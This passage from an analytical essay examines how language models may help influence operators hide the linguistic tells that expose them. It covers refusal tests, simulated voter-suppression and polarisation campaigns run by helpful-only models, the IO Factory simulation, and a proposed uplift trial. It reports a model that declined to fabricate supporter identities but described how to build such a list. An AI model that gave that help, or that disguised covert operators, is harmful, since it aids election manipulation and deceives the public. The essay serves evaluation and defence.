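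Better language is more likely to have had an effect here, because an editor has to read a submission and decide whether to publish it. But several American editors published the GRU persona Alice Donovan despite her awkward grammar, years before ChatGPT existed. To estimate the model's contribution, one would need to know how many pitches the Iranian personas sent before and after they began using it, and how many of those pitches editors rejected in each period.

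The same operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian for social media, and Antoniuk reports that these attracted few likes, views or replies. A model helped with the language of both the articles and the comments, but only the articles appeared in outlets with their own readers. Many of the articles still drew little discussion. OpenAI remarked that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

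### Which cases become public

The ratings rose from no higher than 2 in May 2024 to as high as 5 in October 2026, but this does not show that influence operations became more successful. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases over typical ones. OpenAI also decides which operations to describe and how to rate them, and it still finds weak ones, such as a cluster of accounts it called "Tech and Tariffs", which stayed on one platform and received a rating of 1. A company may also prefer cases that make its safeguards look effective, and outsiders cannot check what it left out.

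Each company sees only the people who use its own models. An operator who downloads an open model and runs it privately appears in no company's logs. Other operators move between providers, so each company may see only part of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions that Anthropic exposed an operation linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

The companies also cannot track most text once it leaves their service. Anthropic relies on public reporting and other companies' data to find out what happened next, so a low rating may sometimes mean that investigators did not find the audience. A high rating does not show that a campaign persuaded anyone. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

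AI companies can notice a suspicious request even if the resulting post is flawless, so their cases are less likely than those found by outside investigators to overrepresent bad writers. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a count of the errors in the posts it matched to the operations described here.

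## What current model evaluations of influence operations measure

AI companies test their models for use in influence operations before release. Some tests check whether the model refuses harmful requests, others whether its output changes what people believe, and others whether it can run a whole campaign.

Two models might differ only in how they edit a foreigner's English. One corrects the errors but leaves the foreign phrasing, and the other removes both. The second is more useful to an operator who wants to pass as a local, so a test that gives both models the same score does not measure how well they remove linguistic tells.

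### Refusal tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 600 prompts, based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half are harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. A model scores well by declining the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time.

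The company also simulated longer conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in these tests 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

Later models have done about as well. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported that Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67% of the harmful prompts safely and refused none of the legitimate ones. It responded appropriately in 90% of the longer conversations. That figure is not comparable with the April ones, because Anthropic had switched to a new set of conversations starting with its tests of Claude Opus 5. Four of the five recent models scored from 90% to 93% on the new set, and the fifth scored 88%. The margins of error were 4 to 6 points, so the test barely separates the models.

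These results show which requests a model will carry out. Uplift depends on how well an operator performs with the model and without it, and a refusal test measures neither. Both models in the thought experiment could score 100% by refusing every request for fake posts.

A request that removes linguistic tells can also look harmless. An operator in St Petersburg and a Russian immigrant in Ohio can both paste in a paragraph and ask for better English. A model that refused such requests would deny the immigrant help and score badly on the legitimate half of the test. In one case, operators told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian, but an ordinary proofreading request can have much the same effect without revealing that intent.

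In the September tests, testers asked Mythos 5.1 for help with a social media campaign. It did the legitimate work on the messages but declined to produce the coordinated posting schedule and the invented account histories that would have disguised the accounts as independent voices. Refusing those parts was sensible, but the linguistic tells are in the messages, so an operator who already had accounts and a schedule could have got what they needed.

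A model can also give some help while refusing. One tester repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining but described how to construct such a list, which Anthropic acknowledged could make the task easier.

### Tests of persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion tests come closer to measuring the harm people worry about. Google DeepMind (2026) has tested models including Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation. In March it was exploring how to run such tests ethically on topics where people may be easier to influence, such as deeply held personal beliefs. It also planned to study audio, images, video and models that carry out tasks on their own.

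Counting manipulative tactics in a model's output does not reliably show how well they work. One study, whose abstract OpenTrain reproduces, measured how often a model behaved manipulatively and, separately, how often the manipulation worked, and found that the first did not consistently predict the second. Results also differed by topic and region, so a finding about health advice in one country may not hold for election posts in another.

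Persuasion tests do not measure how long an operator's account survives or how many people it reaches, because researchers show the messages to participants directly. Bad English could still lower a persuasion score if readers trust awkward posts less. But suppose, as an invented example, that a post changes the minds of 1% of its readers regardless of its grammar. An account with clumsy English reaches 2,000 people before a platform removes it, while a fluent one lasts longer and reaches 40,000. The first changes 20 minds and the second 400, but both would score 1% on a persuasion test. Investigators do not know how much longer fluent accounts last in practice.

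In other evaluations, readers judge whether a person or a model wrote a text, as British readers did in a study by Williams and colleagues. This measures whether readers notice traces of model writing. It can also count an older tell in a text's favor, because a reader may take a missing "the" as a sign of a human writer without considering that the writer may be in another country.

### Anthropic's campaign test

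Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports the company's first test of whether a model could run an influence operation by itself. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The model controlled tools on a simulated social media platform and had to carry a campaign through from start to finish. The simulation included moderation and opponents who pushed back. There were two scenarios:

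- **Voter suppression.** A user directs the model to run a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement and lowers turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate.
- **Domestic polarisation.** A user directs the model to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each culture.

Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have reduced training in refusing harmful requests. This let it measure the models' ability separately from their tendency to refuse. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the score was the average share of these that the model met.

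| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% (about 42 of 70) | 42.1% (about 29) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% (about 38) | 33.7% (about 24) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% (about 29) | 34.0% (about 24) |

Mythos Preview therefore met about four more criteria than Opus 4.6 in one scenario and six more in the other. The card gives no margins of error for these scores, so some of the lead may be due to chance. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received scored close to 0%, because it generally refused from the start.

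In its April election update, Anthropic wrote that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had completed more than half of the tasks. Mythos Preview averaged 50.8% across the two scenarios but did not exceed 50% on the polarisation scenario alone. Opus 4.6 also exceeded 50% on voter suppression.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. On its own, it could not effectively manage personas and networks of accounts, coordinate content delivery, or deceive people at scale. Outside evaluators reached similar conclusions.

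### What the campaign score leaves out

The card does not list the 70 criteria, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them concerns native-sounding writing. The closest thing to it is the polarisation scenario's instruction to tailor messages to a culture, which the scoring may have covered. Even if it did, one criterion out of 70 accounts for only 1.4 percentage points, so a model could go from failing it to meeting it without a noticeable change in the total.

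A more basic obstacle is that the model runs the campaign in this test, so it has no clumsy Russian draft to clean up. The two models in the thought experiment would therefore get the same score.

A low score on these evaluations is no evidence that linguistic tells would survive a model's editing. In the real cases, operators mostly ran their campaigns themselves and used a model to write, translate or polish the text. A model can do this well long before it can manage a network of accounts. In the May 2026 editing experiment, even GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, paraphrased essays well enough that the classifier could not identify most writers' first languages.

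The test also doesn't compare the model with people working without it, which is necessary to measure uplift. Anthropic describes a higher score as greater capability "and therefore greater potential uplift", but it published no score for people doing the same tasks unaided by the model. As a hypothetical example, if a team with ordinary software met 80% of the voter suppression criteria, Mythos Preview's uplift ratio against that team would be about 0.74, meaning the model did worse than the team. If an amateur working alone met 20%, the ratio would be about 3. The published result is compatible with both of these invented human scores.

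Neither ratio would show what happens when people and the model work together, which is how the known operations have used models.

### A newer test that models nearly max out

Anthropic later replaced the 70 criteria with a 32-point scale. In its September 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.1, the model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks across several simulated platforms. The model could create or acquire accounts, post, and track the results, while the simulation imposed obstacles such as account bans and activity limits. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which differed in the number of personas and platforms and the length of the campaign. It reported the median score at the hardest level.

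The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 on voter suppression and 28.5 on polarisation. The best earlier scores were 24.0 on voter suppression, by Mythos 5, and 26.0 on polarisation, by Opus 5. These scores aren't directly comparable with the April percentages because the scoring changed, but they make it hard to conclude that models are bad at the simulated task. Anthropic considers the test close to saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes well between strong models.

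The campaign's targets are also simulated, with Claude playing them. Anthropic accepts that success with them does not establish an effect on real people. The simulation is also least likely to catch the cultural missteps that Claude itself cannot recognise. If the model running the campaign invents a restaurant in an Ohio town, a real resident would know that it does not exist, but another copy of Claude playing the resident may have the same gap in its knowledge and believe the post. Similarly, a simulated reader may not find a chatbot's style odd in the way that an experienced human reader would.

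*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, also has a section on influence campaigns.

### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A company's safety framework sets out which risks it tests for and what results require action. Anthropic has two frameworks. According to its *Voluntary commitments*, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Harmful manipulation falls under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union.

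That framework defines two levels of manipulation risk:

- **Tier 1.** The model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors.
- **Tier 2.** The model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

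Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test was saturated and had no human targets. The caution is reasonable, since trust in a persona and lasting changes of belief can only be observed in people. But it also means that Anthropic's current test cannot determine whether a model has reached the Tier 2 threshold. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic test.

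The tiers depend mainly on how much of the work a model can do alone. Suppose a human team plans a campaign, creates the accounts and posts the material, and uses a model only to turn its awkward drafts into natural English. The model has automated far less than half of the operation, so this ability would not reach Tier 1, though it might remove the clue that would have led an outside researcher to the accounts. Tier 2 is more relevant to tells, because a target who notices a wrong election day may also notice the manipulation, but its definition also requires near-total automation.

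OpenAI's definition of covert influence operations includes concealing "the true identity or intentions of the actors". An evaluation that followed this definition closely would test whether people who examine the false identity can tell that it is false. OpenAI's published investigations provide some evidence from real campaigns, but they are not controlled tests.

### IO Factory

Independent researchers can also build simulations without depending on the tests that companies choose to publish. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* recommends standard tests of persuasion risk and, before elections, simulated attacks on platforms by AI swarms. These swarms are groups of AI accounts that coordinate with one another.

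*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for simulating whole campaigns with three kinds of simulated participant, or agent. "Civilians" are ordinary users who make up the audience. "Operators" run public accounts for the campaign. A "manager" never posts but watches the campaign and gives the operators private guidance. The researchers ran configurations with up to 100,000 agents.

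A campaign goes through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. The framework records what happens to each message along the way:

1. An operator proposes a post, and the software checks that the rules of the current phase allow it.
2. The post goes onto the simulated platform, where feeds and search decide which civilians can see it.
3. If a civilian encounters the post and the encounter meets the criteria for measurement, the software records an exposure.
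4. A language model acts as a judge and assesses the exposure.
5. A fixed rule uses the assessment to decide whether, and by how much, the civilian's beliefs change.

Each civilian has numerical values for beliefs such as trust in a source or support for a policy. The researchers run the simulation with the operators and again without them. The result is a measure called directional lift:

lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with operators − movement towards it without operators

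Suppose a campaign tries to reduce trust in an election office. Average trust falls from 60 to 54 in a run with the operators active and from 60 to 58 in a second run without them. The lift is 6 − 2, or 4 points. Without the second run, the evaluation would also attribute to the campaign the two points that trust would have lost anyway.

With IO Factory, researchers can trace a change in the simulated audience back to the posts that caused it, whereas Anthropic's score, based on a list of success criteria, measures only how much of a campaign a model carried out. Researchers can also keep the campaign the same and change how the feed works to see whether a result depends on the platform.

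The 4-point lift combines the effect of running a campaign with the effect of using AI to run it, because the comparison is with no campaign. A human troll farm might have achieved the same lift. To measure uplift, meaning the model's own contribution, researchers would also need a run with operators who have only the older tools.

The size of the lift also depends on rules that the researchers chose. Olejnik and colleagues state that the judge's assessments are not ground truth and that lift does not estimate real-world persuasion. If they set the software to halve a civilian's trust in a post written in awkward English, removing the awkwardness would increase the lift only because of that rule.

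They also argue that people may no longer be able to distinguish model text reliably from human text by style, and that investigators should look at how accounts coordinate over time. This may be right about the future of detection, but it assumes a loss of linguistic tells that an evaluation would have to measure.

The framework could still help with part of that measurement. A separate experiment with real readers or investigators would first have to establish how often a tell leads to an account's removal, and how soon. A simulation could then use those results to estimate how many exposures the campaign would lose.

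### The evaluations compared

The table includes two earlier studies with human readers, because the company tests described here have published no comparable human baseline.

| Evaluation | Outcome measured | Human baseline | Coverage of linguistic tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 600 election prompts | Appropriate refusal or help | None | None |
| Anthropic's simulated influence conversations | Appropriate responses over several turns | None | None |
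| Wack and colleagues' survey on DC Weekly | Agreement with an article's claim; the site's credibility | Articles copied from other outlets | Indirect, through readers' trust; the copied articles probably had few errors |
| Williams and colleagues' election study | Whether readers think a person wrote the text | Text written by people | Model traces, but not signs of a foreign writer |
| Anthropic's campaign test, April 2026 | Share of 70 criteria met | None published | No first-language traces to remove; possibly cultural fit |
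| Anthropic's campaign test, September 2026 | Score out of 32 | None published | No first-language traces to remove; simulated readers may miss cultural errors |
| Olejnik and colleagues' IO Factory | Change in simulated beliefs | None; the comparison is a run without operators | Only if researchers build in their effect |

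## How to design an uplift test for the loss of tells

None of these evaluations measures how often investigators notice outsiders posing as locals, with and without a model's help. Researchers could test this safely with harmless posts, but nobody appears to have done so. The design below is therefore a proposal, although many of its parts are established practice elsewhere. Some come from human uplift trials, in which researchers give a model to randomly chosen participants and compare their results with those of the rest. Others come from a method that sociologists use to study how well one group understands another.

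| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, an analysis plan registered in advance, judges who do not know who used a model | Established in uplift trials |
| Members of a community judging people who pretend to belong to it | Established in sociology |
| Detection at a fixed false-positive rate | Established for software; proposed here for human investigators |
| Separate arms for older writing tools and for native speakers | Proposed |
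| Subtracting what investigators regain from model traces | Proposed |

### The four arms

Suppose that researchers recruit people who grew up speaking Russian, Chinese, Persian or Arabic and have never lived in the United States. Each volunteer invents a resident of a town in Ohio and runs an account in that person's name for two weeks, posting about subjects such as the weather, school sports and roadworks. The posts appear on a closed copy of a social media site that only the study's participants can see. The writers work under one of four conditions, or arms:

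- Alone. Writers have a search engine, but no translation software, grammar checker or AI.
- Older tools. Writers also have machine translation and a conventional grammar checker.
- Model. Writers have everything in the older-tools arm and a language model.
- Native speakers. People who grew up in the area do the same task without a model.

Researchers randomly assign each volunteer to one of the first three arms, so differences in talent or diligence should even out. The native speakers are a separate group because researchers can't randomly assign a first language.

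| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Alone and older tools | Tells that software removed before language models |
| Older tools and model | The model's uplift |
| Alone and model | The total loss of tells, which overstates the model's contribution |
| Model and native speakers | The signs of an outsider that remain, together with any traces of the model |

Writers in the model arm keep the older tools, because otherwise the test would mix the effect of gaining a model with the effect of losing those tools. The largest laboratory trial of this kind did the same. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Both arms had the internet, and one also had language models.

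The older-tools arm is the hardest to define. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had experience of uplift trials, one of whom said of control conditions that "it's always relative to something". Many current translators and grammar checkers contain language models, so researchers who want to measure what language models have changed since 2022 would need to install software from before then. A company that wants to know what its next model would add should instead give this arm the best model already available for anyone to download. These two comparisons could produce very different uplift figures for the same model.

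Writers can also use a model in different ways. One may draft a post in English and ask the model for corrections, while another describes the post in Persian and lets the model write it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study that separated these uses when testing whether a model helped 527 non-experts plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Some participants used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it, then revised the plan with it on a second day. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

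A test of tells could copy this by asking writers in the "alone" arm to revise their posts afterwards, half with the older tools and half with the model. The half with older tools matters because Gupta and colleagues had no group that revised without the model, so some of the change they measured may have come from the second day's work rather than from the model.

### Keeping the comparison fair

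A writer in the control group can open a chatbot on a phone. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and blocked language models on them and on the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Even so, four of the 76 people in the internet arm later reported occasional AI use.

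Uplift looks smaller if participants in the older-tools arm secretly use the model. If investigators would flag 35% of honest users of older tools and 12% of model users, and a tenth of the older-tools arm cheated, the rate in that arm would fall to 32.7% and the measured uplift would be about 21 points instead of 23. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, notes that bonuses for good work may tempt more people to cheat. Some of the interviewed experts recommended an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing money.

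Participants who know one another may also share advice. If the volunteers come from a few language schools, researchers may do better to assign whole classes to an arm, though they would then need more people.

The model has to stay the same throughout the test. During the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants received new models from OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies released them, so the trial measured the effect of access to that summer's leading models rather than to any single model. An open model run on the researchers' own computers cannot change without their noticing. If they use a commercial model, the company would have to guarantee a fixed version.

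Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. Posts about roadworks should cause few refusals, so the proposed test would measure how well a model disguises a writer, with little interference from its safeguards. An operator who made openly political requests might get less help.

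### What to measure

**First-language accuracy.** A classifier predicts each writer's first language from their posts. The study needs equal numbers of writers for each first language so that researchers can use the index from the editing experiments to correct for guessing. The classifier also needs to work on social media posts, and one trained on learners' essays might not. According to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, earlier researchers found that such classifiers did poorly on scientific writing.

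**Cultural plausibility.** People from the town judge whether a writer really lives there. Sociologists have an established method for this, the Imitation Game, which Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, describe in four steps:

1. Members of a group write questions about life in that group, and other members answer them.
2. About 200 outsiders answer the same questions while pretending to belong.
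3. Software pairs each outsider's answers with a real member's.
4. About 50 new judges from the group examine eight pairs each and say who is the pretender, so that every pair gets two judgements.

The judges' answers produce a pass rate:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses, including "don't know"

If judges made 260 right guesses and 100 wrong ones, and answered "don't know" 40 times, the pass rate would be 1 − (260 − 100) ÷ 400, or 60%. The rate is 0% when judges are always right and 100% when they do no better than chance.

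The proposed test excludes volunteers who have lived in America, because their exposure to American speech would give them an advantage over an operator in St Petersburg. In one study, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, but sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time. Collins and colleagues attribute this to exposure, since blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives and the reverse is rare. Collins, a sociologist who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, took a similar test himself, posing as a physicist. Seven of nine physicists could not tell his answers from a real physicist's, and the other two picked the wrong person. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* adds that the test excluded mathematical questions, so Collins had to talk like a physicist but did not have to do any calculations.

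The judges would compare a volunteer's posts with a real resident's. A human editor should first correct the grammar in both, or the judges may reject a writer for a missing "the" even when the local details are correct. The judges could also message the account with questions, as a suspicious reporter might. That would be a harder test than reading posts, and researchers should report its results separately.

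**Detection by investigators.** Investigators who have exposed covert accounts review a mix of the volunteers' accounts and genuine local ones, without knowing which arm an account came from or how many are genuine. They score each account for suspicion from 0 to 100. The researchers then find the score that only 1% of genuine accounts exceed, and calculate the share of accounts in each arm that score above it. This common threshold prevents an investigator who flags every account from appearing to be good at detection.

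Testing at a 1% false-positive rate requires many genuine accounts. With 100, the rate would depend on a single account. With 1,000, investigators would wrongly flag about ten, and the true rate could still plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The native-speaker arm is too small to supply that many accounts, so the researchers would also have to ask other residents for permission to use their posts. These residents should include immigrants and people who use chatbots, in roughly the proportions found in the town. Otherwise the study would underestimate how often the test wrongly flags honest people.

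Several investigators should score each account. Gupta and colleagues used at least four graders for each plan and could add another when scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale.

Researchers should measure how long investigators take, because a model might slow detection without changing how many accounts they catch. In a trial in another field, by Hong and colleagues, participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, although the share who eventually succeeded was not significantly different. Researchers should set a time limit, such as 30 minutes per account, and record the full 30 minutes for accounts that investigators never flag. Averaging only the successful cases could make detection look easiest in an arm where investigators caught a few obvious impostors in five minutes and missed the rest.

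The detection rate should be the main outcome because it comes closest to what an operator fears. A study that records everything and names no main outcome can always find some difference. Researchers disagree about how much weight a single outcome should carry, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that an uplift study should aim to describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than run one statistical test of whether uplift occurred. That is a good reason for investigators to note what made them suspicious. Their notes could show whether it was a foreign phrase, an invented restaurant or a chatbot's style, and so help explain the detection rate.

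### Why a fluency score will not do

Although software can score the posts for fluency in seconds, and much more cheaply than a test that needs investigators and local readers, a better score does not necessarily mean a lower chance of exposure. Uluslu and colleagues tested minimal edits that corrected learners' errors but left most of the writers' first languages recognisable, and giving the wrong election day would not lower a post's grammar score.

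Native speakers in Ohio make typing mistakes, leave sentences unfinished and ignore commas. A language model does not, so the model arm could easily score higher for fluency than the people it is meant to imitate. The native speakers' score would then no longer be a ceiling, and suspiciously polished text would count as an improvement.

### A role-playing study with chatbots

In the closest existing experiment, reported in *Sword and Shield* (Lim, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 25 people in Singapore played a version of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly an enemy. They played in groups of five on a small online forum. One player in each group, the Disinformer, had to promote an assigned opinion and post false content without being caught. A Moderator, whose role everyone knew, and three ordinary users tried to identify the Disinformer. Each group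 voted four times, and every player had a chatbot.

The Disinformer received the most votes in 5 of the 20 rounds of voting and tied for the most in one more. Choosing at random among the four players with hidden roles would also have been right about five times. Because every group had a chatbot, this result does not establish that chatbots made the Disinformers hard to catch. The voters may have been bad at the game. One group also began voting for a different person each round to guarantee a share of the prize money, so its votes are weak evidence of whom the players suspected.

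Lim and colleagues report that the two Disinformers who relied most on unedited chatbot text were easier to detect than the three who edited it carefully. This fits the evidence that models leave traces, but the comparison includes only five people. One of the successful Disinformers was also unusually lucky, because an innocent player in the group kept claiming to be the culprit.

Players often suspected others for reasons unrelated to how they wrote. In one group, an innocent player who opposed compulsory military service for women was the top suspect three times in a row. In another, players suspected someone for being emotional. A test of tells should therefore give every arm the same uncontroversial topics. If writers in one arm expressed more unpopular opinions, investigators might flag them more often, and the researchers would mistake this for an effect of the writing tools.

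### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. At a false-positive rate of 1%, investigators flag the following shares of accounts:

| Arm | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|
| Alone | 60% |
| Older tools | 35% |
| Model | 12% |

Detection falls from 60% to 12%, a total loss of 48 points. Translation software and grammar checkers account for 25 of those points, because they reduce detection to 35% without the model. The model's uplift is the remaining 23 points. A study without the older-tools arm would have attributed all 48 points to the model, more than doubling its apparent effect.

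If investigators flag about 1% of the native speakers, the same rate as for genuine accounts, then the 12% flagged in the model arm means that some signs of an outsider remain. The investigators' notes may show whether those signs are mostly cultural missteps.

So far, the investigators have looked only for the older tells. Suppose they also learn to recognise model traces, which raises detection in the model arm to 30% at the same false-positive rate. The net loss in detection compared with older tools is then 35 − 30, or 5 points. The model still removes as many of the old tells as before, but investigators recover 18 of the 23 lost points by recognising its traces.

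Those 18 points depend heavily on how many real residents use chatbots. If none did, a chatbot's style would be almost perfect evidence of an impostor. If 20% did, flagging everyone with that style would produce a false-positive rate of about 20%. To bring it back to 1%, investigators would have to ignore most model traces, and detection in the model arm might fall back towards 12%. The same impostor accounts could therefore produce a net loss of 5 points or nearly 23.

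### How many writers the study needs

A standard formula gives the number of writers in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a study would find a difference one time in 20 if none existed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real.

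For 35% and 12%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.3331 ÷ 0.0529, or about 50 writers per arm. For 35% and 30%, it is 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 27 times as many writers, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects. That level would raise the required sample sizes to about 84 and 2,330. Researchers must also allow for dropouts. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 of the 153 participants stopped early or missed too many sessions. At that rate, a study would have to recruit 60 writers to finish with 50.

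Few uplift trials are large enough to detect a five-point difference. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The bioweapons trial that the Future of Life Institute listed for Anthropic in 2025 had groups of eight to ten people.

A small study can also seem to show that a model makes no difference. Suppose a study with 50 writers per arm finds 35% and 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −13 to 23 points. The model might have helped investigators considerably or hindered them as much as in the first version of the example, so the researchers could not conclude that model traces had cancelled out the uplift.

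The formula gives an adequate sample size only if the guessed rates are close to the actual ones. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. With rates that low, their study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a test of tells, if investigators flagged 10% of the older-tools arm instead of 35%, and the model reduced that rate by the same proportion, the study would need about 224 writers per arm instead of 50. Researchers could discover a low rate early by running a pilot study large enough to estimate it reasonably well.

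Researchers should also decide in advance how large a loss would matter. Gupta and colleagues required a difference to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. Under that rule, a 23-point loss would count but a 5-point loss would not, even if a very large study found it statistically significant. Detecting a drop from 35% to 25% would take about 325 writers per arm, which is expensive but possible.

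### Why writers are the unit

If 50 writers each produce 20 posts, an arm contains 1,000 posts. It is tempting to put 1,000 into the calculation, but the posts are not independent. Someone who leaves out "the" on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday, so the second post adds less information than a post by a new person. A correction shows how much less:

effective number of posts = total posts ÷ [1 + (posts per writer − 1) × r]

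Here r measures how alike one writer's posts are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than posts by different writers, and 1 if they are identical in the relevant respect. If r is 0.3, then 1,000 posts from 50 writers give about as much information as 149 independent posts. If r is 1, they give only as much as 50, one for each writer.

The game in *Sword and Shield* has the same problem. Three of the five outright successes came from one group, whose Disinformer had attracted attention early with an off-topic post. Counting 20 votes as 20 separate tests would give that player far too much weight.

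Each writer should contribute one account and one result to the main analysis, because the experiment assigns tools to writers rather than posts, and investigators normally decide whether to flag an account. The study should also use more than a few investigators. If only three people judge every account, the results may reflect little more than their habits.

### Threats to validity

Volunteers are not professional operators, and one Disinformer in *Sword and Shield* admitted to not being a "trained rumour monger". Paskov and colleagues describe this as a common problem, since researchers can't recruit the malicious people a safety study is about. Professionals have practice, supervisors and colleagues who can catch mistakes. But some of them also publish a model's refusals and leave instructions in their headlines, which a volunteer with a bonus at stake might avoid. Using volunteers could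 therefore bias the results in either direction.

The uplift may also depend on participants' skill. On the easiest task in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants, although the trial's uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Weak writers of English might also gain more from a model than fluent ones. Researchers should test participants' English beforehand, divide each skill level evenly between the arms and, if they can afford it, include some professional translators or marketers.

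Investigators may become much better at spotting chatbot writing within months. To account for this, the researchers could have one group judge the accounts immediately and another judge them after training on examples of model writing from outside the test. If the researchers keep the accounts, they can repeat the judging each year with new investigators. Operators will also adapt, but repeating the test won't measure this because the stored accounts stay the same.

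The experiment also makes investigators more suspicious than usual, because they know that some of the accounts are false, just as the players of Werewolf knew that their group contained exactly one Disinformer. On a real platform, most people scroll past an odd sentence without thinking about its author. The study would therefore measure how well investigators recognise an impostor when they are looking for one, but not how often people become suspicious on their own.

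Models change faster than researchers can finish a large trial, and an uplift study is hard to repeat because testing each new model requires new participants. As an easier but partial check, researchers could save the unaided drafts and have each new model correct them. This would show whether newer models remove more of the tells, but not how people would use those models.

Repeated studies can also mislead if the baseline changes each time. Suppose each year's study compares a new model with last year's and finds a loss of 4 points. Each loss looks minor, but after five years investigators have lost 20 points. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping the "alone" arm the same in every study would show the total loss.

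Most of the research is in English, and a result from Ohio may not apply to Morocco or Poland. Models may make more cultural mistakes when writing for those countries, but fewer investigators may be able to recognise them. At least one repeat of the study should use a language with much less text online than English, and judges who live where people speak it.

Finally, a test of single posts can understate the difference a model makes over months of activity. Suppose that each post has a 3% chance of containing an obvious tell if the writer uses older tools, and a 1% chance if the writer uses a model. A test of single posts would find a difference of 2 percentage points. After 50 posts, if the errors are independent, 78% of the first group and 39% of the second would have posted at least one obvious tell. The researchers could show different investigators 1, 10 or 50 posts from the same account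 to see how quickly the gap grows.

Even 50 posts would not reproduce a campaign. Olejnik and colleagues note that a message's effect can depend on its source, how often people see it and whether they trust the account. Operators also build relationships with other users, some of whom may ask awkward questions. Hong and colleagues kept most of their participants for eight weeks, so a longer test is feasible, but it would cost far more than a two-week one.

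These limits belong in the result itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for claims that names the participants, the task, the comparison and the uncertainty. For the invented example, a claim in this form might read:

> Access to this model lowered the detection rate by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 39) compared with translation software and a grammar checker. The participants were adults who had never lived in the United States and who posed as Ohio residents for two weeks. The result may not apply to professional operators, other languages or longer campaigns.

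### What to publish and what to withhold

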